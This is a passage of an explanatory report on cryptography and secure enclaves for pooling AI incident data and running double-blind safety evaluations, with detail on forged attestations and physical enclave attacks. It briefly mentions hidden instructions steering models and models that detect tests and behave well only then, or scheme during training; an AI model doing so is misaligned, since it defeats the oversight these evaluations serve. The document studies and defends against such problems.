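- The key holder subtracts 37 × 300 from 200, which leaves a remainder of 199. Dividing by 20 gives 9.95, which rounds to 10, the sum of 3 and 7.

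In real systems the key is a long list of numbers, and developers can encrypt without knowing it. The errors protect the key, which anyone who knew enough of the encrypted values could otherwise find with school algebra. Finding it despite the errors means solving a problem called "learning with errors", which cryptographers believe, but have not proved, is very hard. The errors grow with every addition and much faster with every multiplication, and once they are too large the rounding gives wrong answers. To prevent this in long calculations, the server has to keep refreshing the encrypted numbers, which takes a lot of computing and makes the method slow.

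If a person or an AI system found a fast way to solve the learning with errors problem, anyone who had stored the encrypted counts could read them, even years later. Developers that need their data to stay secret for decades therefore have a reason to prefer secret sharing, if they can find organisations that will not collude.

The closest precedent for pooling AI incidents uses homomorphic encryption. In *SCRAM*, de Castro, Lo and colleagues (2020) describe a platform they built at MIT for companies to pool data on their losses from cyberattacks. Companies usually keep such losses quiet for fear of damaging their reputations or helping competitors. A single key holder could have decrypted each company's data, so SCRAM divides the power to decrypt among the participants. According to Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most*, a central server computes on data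 it cannot read, and decrypting anything requires every participant's key. Each company protects its data by agreeing to decrypt only the final result.

MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments* reports that the first run covered 50 incidents at seven companies averaging 50,000 employees and $24 billion in annual revenue. The costliest failures included poor malware protection, poor management of security logs, and attackers communicating through network ports that should have been closed. Each caused total losses of more than $1 million. All the companies had said they blocked unauthorised ports, so the pooled data revealed a weakness that a survey of their defences would have missed, the kind of finding a custodian of AI safety data would hope for.

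The first run also showed how hard it is to correct data that nobody can see. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (Trocoso-Pastoriza, Mermoud and colleagues, 2022) notes that one company had formatted its data wrongly. This may be why *Mind the Gap*, a later paper by members of the SCRAM team (Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues), counts only six companies in that run. The 2022 paper also criticises SCRAM for relying on a central body and for handling only counts and sums. Its own design draws incident records automatically from a standard database at each organisation, so that a group can count intrusions by type of malware. A custodian could count AI incidents by type in the same way if developers agreed on the categories.

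The later round that Reynolds and colleagues describe involved 25 companies with combined revenue of $23 billion. The companies reported how well they had implemented 22 security measures, along with every incident between January 2021 and June 2023 that cost more than $5,000. The average loss was $145,000 per incident and $9,280 per company per year, which implies only about four incidents. The results also broke down the losses by each of the 22 measures and sorted the incidents into five cost bands. With so few incidents, breakdowns like these can come close to describing individual incidents.

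Magrefty, a master's student at MIT, tested this weakness in *Advancing SCRAM*. Magrefty used linear programming, a method for finding which values fit a set of constraints, and showed that SCRAM's totals revealed sensitive information about individual companies even though the encryption had not failed. Magrefty also found existing privacy safeguards inadequate for such small groups and proposed new ones. Larger groups should have less trouble. *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters* (Weitzner, 2024) presents data from 84 municipalities, but there are far fewer than 84 developers of the most advanced AI models.

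### Finding attacks that two developers have both seen

A developer can't use totals to find out whether a particular attack has hit anyone else. Suppose C and E each keep a list of jailbreaks that attackers have used on their models. They want to know which jailbreaks appear on both lists without revealing the rest. Private set intersection, a kind of multiparty computation, finds the overlap and keeps everything else hidden.

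One common version works because raising a number to one power and then another gives the same result in either order. All the arithmetic in this example is modulo 23.

1. C and E convert each jailbreak into a number with the same public formula. One that is on both lists becomes 5.
2. C raises 5 to its secret power, 3, and gets 10. E raises 5 to its secret power, 7, and gets 17.
3. They exchange the disguised numbers. C raises 17 to the power 3 and gets 14. E raises 10 to the power 7 and also gets 14.
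4. They compare the results and find the match. A jailbreak on only one list matches nothing and stays disguised.

Real systems use vastly larger numbers, so that nobody can feasibly work out the secret powers. The security again rests on an unproven assumption. C and E need the secret powers because, if they compared only the outputs of the public formula, either could run guesses through the formula and look for the results on the other's list. This would be easy for entries such as attackers' internet addresses.

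When a remote query searches for a new attack, the program reveals to every developer that the attack exists. Private set intersection solves this problem because a developer that has not seen the attack learns nothing about it. A dishonest developer can still pad its list with guessed attacks to find out whether the other developer has seen them, so the two sides may want to limit the length of their lists.

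A bigger limitation is that attackers rarely repeat themselves word for word. Duddu and He (2026) point out in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* that private set intersection finds exact or close matches, but not entries that mean the same thing in different words. It would therefore work better for stolen credentials, malicious files and account details than for jailbreaks, which attackers can easily reword.

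Biosecurity already uses a related technique. SecureDNA, a free screening service, checks orders for synthetic DNA against a database of dangerous sequences. The DNA maker's software disguises short stretches of each order with the help of several key servers, and the database compares them with hazards disguised in the same way. This keeps both the order and the list of hazards private, since the list could help someone planning an attack. Microsoft's Edge browser does a similar check, using homomorphic encryption to find out whether a new password has appeared in a data breach, according to Fortune's *Besides keeping data safe this emerging tech could be a key trust* (2024).

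### What it costs

Secure addition takes little computing power. Abbe and colleagues describe their protocol as extremely fast even with several thousand participants, and the Boston study ran in ordinary web browsers. A custodian that only wanted monthly incident counts would spend far more on lawyers and meetings than on computing.

More complicated calculations soon take a lot of resources. Trocoso-Pastoriza and colleagues explain that multiparty computation needs little computing power but a lot of communication, so most systems use only three or four computing parties. Hundreds of developers could still contribute data, as employers did in Boston, if a few servers did the computing. Homomorphic encryption needs less communication but much more computing. In 2024 the cryptographer Nigel Smart told Fortune that computing on encrypted data was perhaps 100,000 times slower than computing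 on unencrypted data.

This rules out much of what a custodian would like to do with text, such as having a language model read the 24 incident reports and summarise their causes without anyone seeing the reports. In their review of earlier systems, Duddu and He write that cryptographic methods of running such models reportedly take hundreds of seconds per token (a word or part of a word). At 200 seconds per token, a 500-token summary would take more than a day. Duddu and He have a rival design to promote, but even a system 100 times faster would take about 17 minutes to write a summary that an ordinary chatbot produces in seconds. Their design runs the model inside a secure enclave, which is far faster but requires everyone to trust the company that made the chip.

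## How secure enclaves hide a computation from the machine's operator

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a part of a processor that encrypts its memory and blocks access by the machine's operator. The five developers could send their 24 incident reports to an enclave on a server run by the custodian. A language model inside the enclave could summarise the causes, and the custodian would see only the summary. An ordinary server could not guarantee this, because its administrator can read everything in its memory. The enclaves in today's servers, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system.

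### From a secret in the chip to the release of data

Besides encryption, the method needs a way to convince developer C, remotely, that the custodian's server really has an enclave and is running the agreed software. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) sets out the steps for doing this.

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
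2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory. The chip destroys this key when the enclave stops.
3. As the software loads, each layer "measures" the next one before handing over control. It does this by computing a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the software changes.
4. The chip signs an attestation, which lists the measurements and includes a public key that the enclave has just created.
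5. The attestation must also contain a random number that C chose a moment earlier. Without it, the custodian could replay an old attestation from a day when the server was running honest software.
6. C checks the signature, the random number and the measurements. If they are all as expected, C uses the enclave's public key to open an encrypted connection and sends its seven reports. If anything differs, C sends nothing.

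A toy version of step 3 shows how the measurements catch a change in any layer. The firmware has the number 12, the operating system 45 and the summarising program 7. The calculation starts with 12. For each further layer, it multiplies the running figure by 31, adds the layer's number and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101. The result is 13 after the operating system and 6 after the program, so C expects a 6. If the custodian swaps in operating system 46, which secretly copies the reports to a disk, the results are 14 and then 37, and C doesn't send its reports. It would be easy to find other software that gives a 6 under this toy rule. AMD's chips use a hash called SHA-384, and nobody knows how to find different software with the same SHA-384 hash.

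Each developer makes these checks itself, so C doesn't have to rely on A's judgement or the custodian's. According to Trask and colleagues, the only power that whoever launches the enclave has and the others lack is the power to switch it off. A custodian could still use that power to stop a computation if it expected to dislike the answer.

### What a developer learns from a matching hash

A measurement of 6 is useless to C unless C knows which software produces it. The custodian could publish its source code, but two people who turn the same source code into a working program usually get slightly different files, for example because the files record when each person made them, and so the hashes differ too. C can then tell that the server is running some fixed piece of software, but not what that software does. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who starts from the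 public source code gets an identical file and the same hash. This lets C check the measurement by rebuilding the software or paying an auditor to do it, and a single honest person who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

Reproducible builds are hard to achieve in practice. Trask and colleagues used Google's Confidential Space, a commercial enclave service, to test a Gemini model on secret questions. They concede that outsiders cannot reproduce individual builds of the service's operating system, because the build process uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation. The other participants therefore had to trust Google more than the design requires.

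The trusted computing base is everything that has to work properly for the enclave to keep data secret. It includes the firmware, the operating system, the software that launches programs and the programs themselves, and a flaw in any of them could expose the data. If the agreed operating system allowed remote logins, for example, an administrator could wait until C had checked the attestation, then log in and change the summarising program. Operating systems for enclaves therefore have to omit support for remote login, keyboards and screens. The lowest layers are closed source, so nobody outside Intel or AMD can rebuild them. However, every customer gets the same version, so an operator cannot give an altered one to a particular victim.

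*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer from the company Confidential.ai, lists what a user of AMD's enclaves has to trust. AMD must have put no backdoor in the chip, must keep its root keys safe and must have written security firmware without exploitable flaws. Whoever houses the machine must not attack it physically, and the user's own program must be sound. In the primer's words, such a system "trades trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one". *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of cryptographic tools for AI, adds that nothing in the design would stop a chip maker and a spy agency from issuing valid attestations for a fake enclave. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies, so this may matter more to a Chinese developer than to the other members of an industry scheme.

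Even a perfect attestation is no evidence that the answer is good. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes an enclave in which a language model scores grant applications. The enclave would sign each score together with hashes of the application, the model and the scoring rules, so an auditor could later confirm which application, model and rules produced the score. In structured transparency, this is called output verification. But the score could still be unfair, and an applicant could hide instructions to the model in the application. Hidden instructions would be a worse problem for a custodian, because incident reports often contain prompts that made a model misbehave.

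### Speed compared with multiparty computation

Language models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate from the main processor, so the protection has to cover both chips and the connection between them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes two ways to do this. Some GPUs, starting with Nvidia's H100, have their own enclave features. They decrypt data internally and turn off debugging and performance counters while they work. Engineers can also extend the main processor's enclave to include a GPU without these features.

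Running a language model on a confidential GPU slows it only slightly. Allen and colleagues cite a benchmark on Nvidia's confidential GPUs in which the overhead was under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. Most of the overhead comes from encrypting the traffic between the main processor and the GPU. It is probably lower for the larger model because that model spends more time computing for each piece of data it receives. Trask and colleagues give a figure of less than 5% for the H100, but it comes from Nvidia, which sells the chip.

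Dedicated circuits on the main processor encrypt the memory, leaving the cores free for other work. Checking an attestation adds a little time at the start. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, timed the check on an Intel TDX machine rented from Google Cloud. An additional check took 5.2 milliseconds, or 36% of the time for the standard one, so the standard check took about 14 milliseconds. Producing the attestation and sending it over the internet takes longer, but a developer needs to do it only once per session.

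Multiparty computation, by contrast, would take more than a day to write a 500-token summary of the incident reports. Allen and colleagues say the best system takes about five minutes per token, even for a Llama model with only 7 billion parameters. If an unprotected GPU could write the summary in ten seconds, an enclave with a 7% overhead would add less than one second.

Multiparty computation protects the developers unless enough of the servers collude. An enclave protects them as long as the chip maker is honest and competent and nobody tampers with the machine. Attacks published in the year before Trask and colleagues' paper show that a cloud provider can sometimes read the data in an enclave without the chip maker's help. Trask and colleagues are therefore too generous when they argue that the two would have to collude, and that a provider who physically inspected the memory would find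 only encrypted text.

### Systems already in use

Apple and Google both use this approach to answer requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs on servers with Apple's own chips, and Apple publishes the software so that outside researchers can inspect it. Google hired the security consultancy NCC Group to examine its equivalent, Private AI Compute. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes a review by ten consultants that took 100 person-days between April and September 2025. They studied the overall architecture and then selected components, including the code for attestation and encryption. The review was substantial, but Google commissioned it, and it could cover only the software as it stood at the time.

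Apple designs the chips, writes the software and runs the servers, so its users are not protected by the need for two companies to collude. A custodian would be better protected if it bought its servers from one company and rented space from another.

Ethereum, a blockchain, is in some ways a closer precedent for a custodian that developers don't trust. Allen and colleagues report that trusted computing now helps build nearly half of its blocks. Some blockchain networks let anyone add their own machine if it presents a valid attestation. Users of these networks depend on the enclave to stop the operator from cheating, as developers would if a custodian ran its own server.

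### The physical attacks of autumn 2025

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on server enclaves. All three require physical access to the machine, and none needs expensive equipment.

| Attack | Researchers | Cost of equipment | Products affected | What an attacker could obtain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven, Birmingham and Durham | About $50 | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors; AMD SEV-SNP | Secrets in enclave memory |
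| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Up to $1,000 | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors | Contents of enclave memory |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue and the firm van Schaik | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX on newer Xeon processors; AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 processors; Nvidia's attestation, indirectly | Intel attestation keys; signing keys inside AMD enclaves |

SGX is an older Intel design that protects single programs. KU Leuven says its Battering RAM device costs less than 50 euros, and Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the equipment for Battering RAM and WireTap at $50 to $1,000. Earlier research had led people to expect much higher costs. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) cite a previous estimate of around $170,000 for this kind of equipment and say a hobbyist could build theirs.

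TEE.fail did the most damage because it exposed the keys behind Intel's attestations on machines that Intel rated as fully up to date. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that the TEE.fail team forged an attestation with nonsensical measurements and it still passed at Intel's highest level of trust. A custodian with such a key could run the summarising program on an ordinary computer and send C a forged attestation with the expected measurements. The attestation would pass all of C's checks, and the custodian could read the seven reports as they arrived.

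The team also passed Nvidia's check with no protection in place by presenting an attestation from a GPU in a different computer. They obtained the master key that kept all users' data private on Secret, a blockchain network with a market value of $57 million.

The chip makers did not treat these attacks as faults in their products. Intel repeated in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such attacks are out of scope, and AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD gave the same answer to a report from a group that included KU Leuven and Birmingham researchers. SecurityWeek wrote that the companies did not appear concerned about Battering RAM.

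In fairness to the chipmakers, they never claimed that server enclaves could withstand physical attack. The original SGX, made for PCs, had stronger protection but could encrypt only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel gave up some of that protection to reach a terabyte, and enclaves would be of little use for large AI models without the extra memory. However, Chuang and colleagues found that many customers bought enclaves so they would not have to trust the machine's operator. Intel has indicated that no software update can repair the memory encryption in its current chips, so those chips will stay vulnerable for as long as people use them.

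AMD has made at least one exception. In December 2025, it released fixes as an extra precaution for a different attack that needs physical access, which it describes in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

This also limits how well enclaves can protect model weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite RAND, a research organisation, which strongly recommends enclaves for protecting the weights of dangerous models from the most capable attackers, including governments. But RAND recommends only enclaves that protect against physical attacks, and Intel and AMD do not promise this protection.

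### Software flaws in 2026

Enclaves are supposed to stop an operator who attacks through software, so a flaw that allows such an attack counts as a real failure. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (April 2026) describes a flaw, found by researchers at ETH Zurich, that could let someone with administrator rights interfere with a protected virtual machine. AMD had already released fixes for four series of its EPYC server processors in November and December 2025. The notice lists the minimum firmware version that an attestation should show for each series, so C can refuse to send data to a machine that hasn't been updated. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* acknowledges another report of a way for a malicious operator to undermine the same protection.

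In May 2026, Shen and Qin showed in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that a developer cannot rely on the version number if the server uses Milan processors, the first EPYC generation with SEV-SNP. They extracted a Milan chip's root secret using software alone. Anyone who has that secret can forge an attestation for any firmware version, including the latest. AMD replied that one of its experts saw no need for action, because the attack depended on a flaw AMD had already disclosed. This is a weak answer, since the earlier disclosure does not protect a developer who receives a forged attestation today. A cautious developer should probably refuse to send data to any Milan machine.

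Shen and Qin also review well over a dozen earlier attacks on AMD's enclaves, including one from 2025 that stole the input data of neural networks. AMD has since added a feature that blocks software attacks of that type, but TEE.fail bypassed it using physical access. Allen and colleagues describe an error in Intel's chips, known as ÆPIC Leak, that let attackers extract secrets and forge attestations without physical access to the machine.

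### When the custodian holds the machine

In today's clouds, the company that houses a server usually also runs its software. Asad and colleagues explain that AMD's design is meant to protect against attacks this company makes through software, but relies on the company not to tamper with the hardware. A custodian with an enclave in its own office would both house the server and run its software. If the developers fear the custodian, the enclave gives them little protection, because the custodian could buy the equipment for tampering for less than $1,000 and has all the time it needs.

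The enclave would still protect an honest custodian from other people. Hackers who broke in over the internet would find only encrypted memory, and so would employees without access to the server room. The chip destroys the temporary key when the enclave stops, so if the agreed software saves no copies, there will be no reports to seize when a court order arrives a month later. These protections are a considerable benefit because theft and court orders are the two dangers that honesty alone cannot remove. But a court could still order the custodian to tamper with the next month's computation.

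One way to protect developers from the custodian is to have a cloud company house the server. This only works if the developers can tell where the server is, and standard attestation shows what software is running but not who has the machine. A custodian could claim to be renting a machine from Google while forging attestations with a key taken from a machine on its own premises.

Several schemes try to fill this gap. Intel lets owners sign certificates for their machines, and AMD offers cloud companies a special signing key that identifies them. Sakurai proposes a version for all the main types of enclave, in which an organisation signs the unique identity number of each of its chips and C checks that the number in the attestation is on the list. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of chips and their locations, and adds a machine only after a majority of members vote for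 it. Sakurai's scheme is quicker and cheaper, but it assumes that everyone with access to the organisation's machines is honest. It could prove that Google has the server, for example, but C would still have to decide whether to trust Google.

A custodian may have good reason to avoid the major cloud companies that offer enclaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic name these as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and all three also belong to the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing pilot as AI developers. A custodian that used one of them would be storing records of developers' worst incidents in a competitor's building. A smaller hosting company with no AI models of its own would avoid this conflict, though it might guard its buildings less well.

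The custodian could also use chips from several vendors. Suppose it runs the same computation on an Intel machine and an AMD machine, and publishes the total only if their results match. Suppose also that an attacker has an independent 10% chance of breaking into each machine. The attacker must break into both to get a false total published, so the chance of that falls from 10% to 1%. But each machine holds all the data, so breaking into either one is enough to read it, and the chance of a leak rises from 10% to 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). With three vendors, the chance of a false total is 0.1% and the chance of a leak is 27%. Allen and colleagues similarly credit decentralised systems with better integrity and availability, but not with better secrecy.

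Secret sharing reverses this trade-off. If each machine holds one share of each count, the chance of a leak falls to 1%, but an attacker who controls either machine can change the total unless the machines also use secret tags. This combination would suit monthly incident counts, but not the summary of the 24 reports, which would again take more than a day.

These figures also hold only if the two break-ins are independent, and they would not be if the custodian held both machines. TEE.fail worked against both Intel and AMD, so the same people could attack each machine with similar equipment. Using several vendors helps much more if a different organisation houses each machine.

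The remaining option is to guard the machine physically. The developers could insist on a locked room that opens only with two keys, one held by the custodian and the other by someone the developers choose, with cameras that both sides can watch. The Proof of Cloud Alliance already uses similar measures, including member visits to the machines and radio tags that reveal tampering. Occasional visits would not be enough, since TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes, according to the post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. The guarding would also have to begin before the server reached the room, because someone who copied its attestation key in a warehouse could keep using it unless the new owner reset the machine on delivery.

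## Safety evaluations in which each side keeps its material secret

An enclave can also protect two parties from each other. Safety evaluations need this because the evaluator has test questions that the developer should not see, and the developer has model weights that it will not hand over. To confirm that a model had passed a secret test, a custodian would have to bring the questions and the weights together.

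In most outside evaluations, the evaluator is the side that risks exposing its material. It sends its questions through the developer's API, the interface that customers' software uses, and the developer's servers receive them as readable text. Even an honest developer could then accidentally train its next model on them if a log of the questions ended up in the training data. Xu and colleagues looked for leaked test questions in 31 language models, and Trask and colleagues read the results as strong evidence of leakage in about half of the models.

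Developers have good reason not to risk giving evaluators their model weights. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes how Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full weights then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. As far as Trask and colleagues know, no developer has ever given an outside evaluator readable weights of a frontier model just to keep a test secret.

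### The mutual privacy problem

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define this conflict using two sets. Each side has a private set, the information it wants to hide, and a required set, the information it needs from the other side. A privacy problem exists when one side's required set overlaps with the other's private set, and it is mutual when this happens in both directions.

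An evaluator measuring a model's hacking skills needs a version without safeguards, since the ordinary version may refuse. The developer wants to keep that version private because of the damage it could do. The developer rarely needs to read the test questions, but it wants to know that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits. The easiest way to check is to watch what the evaluator does, which reveals the questions.

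Bucknall and colleagues argue that developers and researchers have worked on protecting the developer's model but neglected the evaluator's tests. Some developers offer "zero data retention", a promise not to store a customer's prompts, but evaluators cannot check that they keep it. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, were wary of exposing their fully private questions, so they tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set. Research proposals also leave the evaluator's material exposed. Remote queries reveal the evaluator's code to the model's owner, and the proposals for auditing models with zero-knowledge proofs assume that the owner can see the audit. Evaluators have little power to demand better terms because most evaluations are voluntary and the developer can refuse.

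The paper cites Volkswagen as an example of cheating on a known test. The company's cars contained software that recognised the conditions of the official US emissions test and changed how the engine behaved during it, which was possible because the test procedure was public. An AI developer would find cheating easier, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

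Secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether a test is any good. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an official body could accredit evaluators, and that only tests on sensitive subjects need full secrecy. Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to help evaluators. After an early audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic said that it could have helped the auditors find worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that deeper access to the model would bring most of the same benefit. This reply is weak as long as developers refuse that access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outsiders' access to models' internals as "currently highly limited".

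The two sides can use an intermediary that both trust to see everything. *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private testing, describes this option and another that replaces the intermediary with an enclave. The enclave looks better for a custodian, because a custodian acting as the intermediary would hold both the model weights and the test questions, and a thief who broke in would get both.

### The 2024 trial with GPT-2

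OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic tried the enclave option in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes this trial run, which used no secret material from either side. GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's own models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, stood in for the Institute's confidential questions.

Anthropic and the Institute each ran a PySyft server that held its own asset and a mock version of it. As in a remote query, a researcher wrote the code using the mock versions. Here, though, both sides had to approve the code, along with rules about what could go in and come out. The model and the questions were then sent over encrypted connections to an enclave on Microsoft's cloud. The enclave, which combined an AMD processor with an Nvidia H100 GPU, ran the test, sent the results to the researcher and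 shut down.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files into the enclave, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. The participants spent the other 27 minutes or so writing the evaluation and agreeing to it. A real evaluation would have far more code to review and would probably involve lawyers on both sides, so writing and agreeing to it would still take most of the time.

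The trial protected the weights but not the model's architecture, which the outside researcher could see in full. This did no harm with GPT-2, but developers of frontier models treat architecture as a trade secret. Participants also found the technical detail overwhelming. They asked for something like the padlock icon in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without users having to read the certificates.

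### Attestable Audits

One researcher received the result of the 2024 trial. A public regulator or a custodian would want a result that anyone could check. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a three-step protocol for providing one.

1. Preparation. The developer loads its encrypted model into an enclave. If the model is too large to test there, the enclave makes a compressed copy and signs a statement that links the two.
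2. Audit. The developer loads the model into a fresh enclave, and the auditor loads its questions and code. The enclave runs the code in a sealed-off area, so that neither side's software can tamper with the process. It then publishes a single overall score in a public log, with a signed statement that ties the score to hashes of the model, the code and the questions.
3. Use. A member of the public sends a prompt to the model, which also runs in an enclave. The enclave checks that the model's hash matches the one in the log, and returns the answer with a signed statement that it came from the audited model.

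The team built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which could not use a GPU. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They stored each of the model's weights in 4 bits to save memory. They compared the enclave with an ordinary processor and with a GPU that ran the model at 16 bits.

| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
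| Accuracy on a general-knowledge test (MMLU) | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

Running in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give the overhead as 21.7 times, but that figure matches the cost of the ordinary processor without an enclave. Either way, most of the extra cost comes from not using a GPU. The enclave itself roughly doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine. GPUs with their own enclave features avoid most of this cost.

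Compression is a bigger problem for a safety audit than cost. The enclave and the ordinary processor ran the same compressed model, and their accuracy scores are close enough that the difference could be chance. The GPU scored 7.5 points higher than the enclave, which is probably too large a difference to be chance. The protocol would let a developer audit the compressed model and offer the public the full one, on the assumption that the two behave alike. The toxicity scores of 2.4% and 2.6% are weak evidence for this assumption, because they represent only 12 and 13 toxic answers out of 500.

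### The double-blind evaluations of Gemini

In August 2026 Google announced the first evaluations in which both sides had real secrets to protect. The evaluations tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model that had been on general release for a year. The first evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that Miles Brundage launched in January 2026 after leading policy research at OpenAI. Singapore's AI Safety Institute followed, using its own private prompts to try to get the model to produce content that would be harmful in Singapore.

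AVERI took its prompts from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts before, and they covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The test ran on Google's cloud, on one Nvidia H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory and an Intel processor with TDX. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure.

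1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers its prompts and its own code.
2. One side starts an enclave and pays for it.
3. Each side requests an attestation and checks which software the enclave is running.
4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, each side can upload a mock version of its asset for the other to practise on.
5. Each side uploads its real asset and its code, and may black out sensitive parts of the code.
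6. Each side reads what it can of the other's code and approves it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever side they agreed should have it.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses. Only AVERI could decrypt the responses, and its staff graded them. This arrangement fixes a weakness of remote queries, in which the developer sees the answer first and can withhold it.

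Step 6 is difficult because each side has to approve code that it cannot fully read. Code that Google hid from AVERI might copy AVERI's prompts and send them to Google. Trask and colleagues address this with an allow-list. The code that runs a language model consists mostly of simple operations from public libraries, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, and the trade secret lies in how the developer combines them. A tool called syft-restrict therefore checks that the blacked-out lines use only operations on an agreed list, which leaves out everything that can send data over a network. AVERI would then know that the hidden lines cannot send its prompts anywhere, even without knowing what they calculate. The same method can hide an evaluator's grading code from a developer.

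Even with an allow-list, hidden code can conceal a copy of the prompts in the model's responses, so the two sides also have to control who receives the output, as they did here.

Gemini did not meet this standard. Rewriting it to use only operations from open-source libraries would have taken too much work, so Google left in some proprietary code, and AVERI could not inspect all of it or check it against the list. Google told AVERI, which accepted this. AVERI was already relying on Google to verify the attestation and to supply operating-system builds that outsiders could not reproduce.

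Google therefore owned the model, housed the machine and vouched for the software on it. It also had the physical access that attacks such as TEE.fail require. AVERI's prompts were well protected against accidental exposure, because they never entered Google's ordinary logs, but much less protected against a determined effort by Google to read them. There is no sign of such an effort, and accidents are probably more common, but a government testing a model on classified material would want stronger protection.

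The evidence that the evaluation worked comes from its participants. Every author of the technical paper belongs to one of the five organisations involved, and half of the thirty list Google as an affiliation. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI took no payment for the evaluation. AVERI does not accept money from frontier AI companies, but it does accept free use of their models, including Google DeepMind's.

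### How far the results apply to the public model

The public did not learn from either evaluation how safe Gemini is. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and the partners published the method without a score. A custodian could use the same method and publish the score, but readers would still need to interpret it carefully.

The score applies to whichever weights the developer loaded into the enclave. The evaluator cannot see them, so a developer could submit a better-behaved model than the one it sells. The third step of Attestable Audits would expose such a swap only if the developer also served customers from enclaves. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes special hardware that could confirm that an evaluation ran on the relevant model while hiding the model's details.

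Even a test run on the right weights can miss how the product behaves. Hurel and colleagues distinguish a model from a system, which adds safety filters, a user interface and connections to other data. A filter might block a dangerous answer that the model alone would give, and access to a web browser or email account might expose the model to hidden instructions that were absent from the test.

The questions are secret only from the developer, because the model has to read them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) warns that models can increasingly tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour in response. A prompt asking for help with a nerve agent may look like a test even if no model has seen it before. Secrecy prevents a model from memorising answers, but does little to stop it from behaving well only when it suspects a test.

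Apollo has also proposed that outsiders examine models partway through training. According to MINT Research, Apollo expects signs of scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own goals) to be visible during training but not in the final version. A double-blind test of the finished model would therefore miss them.

### Rules for outside access

Laws are starting to require outside scrutiny without explaining how to do it securely. According to MINT Research, a new Illinois law will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits from January 2028. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the code does not specify what this means. *The 2026 Singapore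 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that the secure auditing infrastructure in place falls short of what is possible.

In March 2026, the US standards agency NIST announced in *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models, would work with OpenMined on evaluations where the data, the model or the questions have to stay confidential. The work will use PySyft and is meant to inform voluntary standards. The agreement is for research, and the announcement names no developer that has agreed to take part.

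Hurel and colleagues wrote their framework for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after three workshops in late 2025. The framework adopts three levels of access from Charnock and colleagues.

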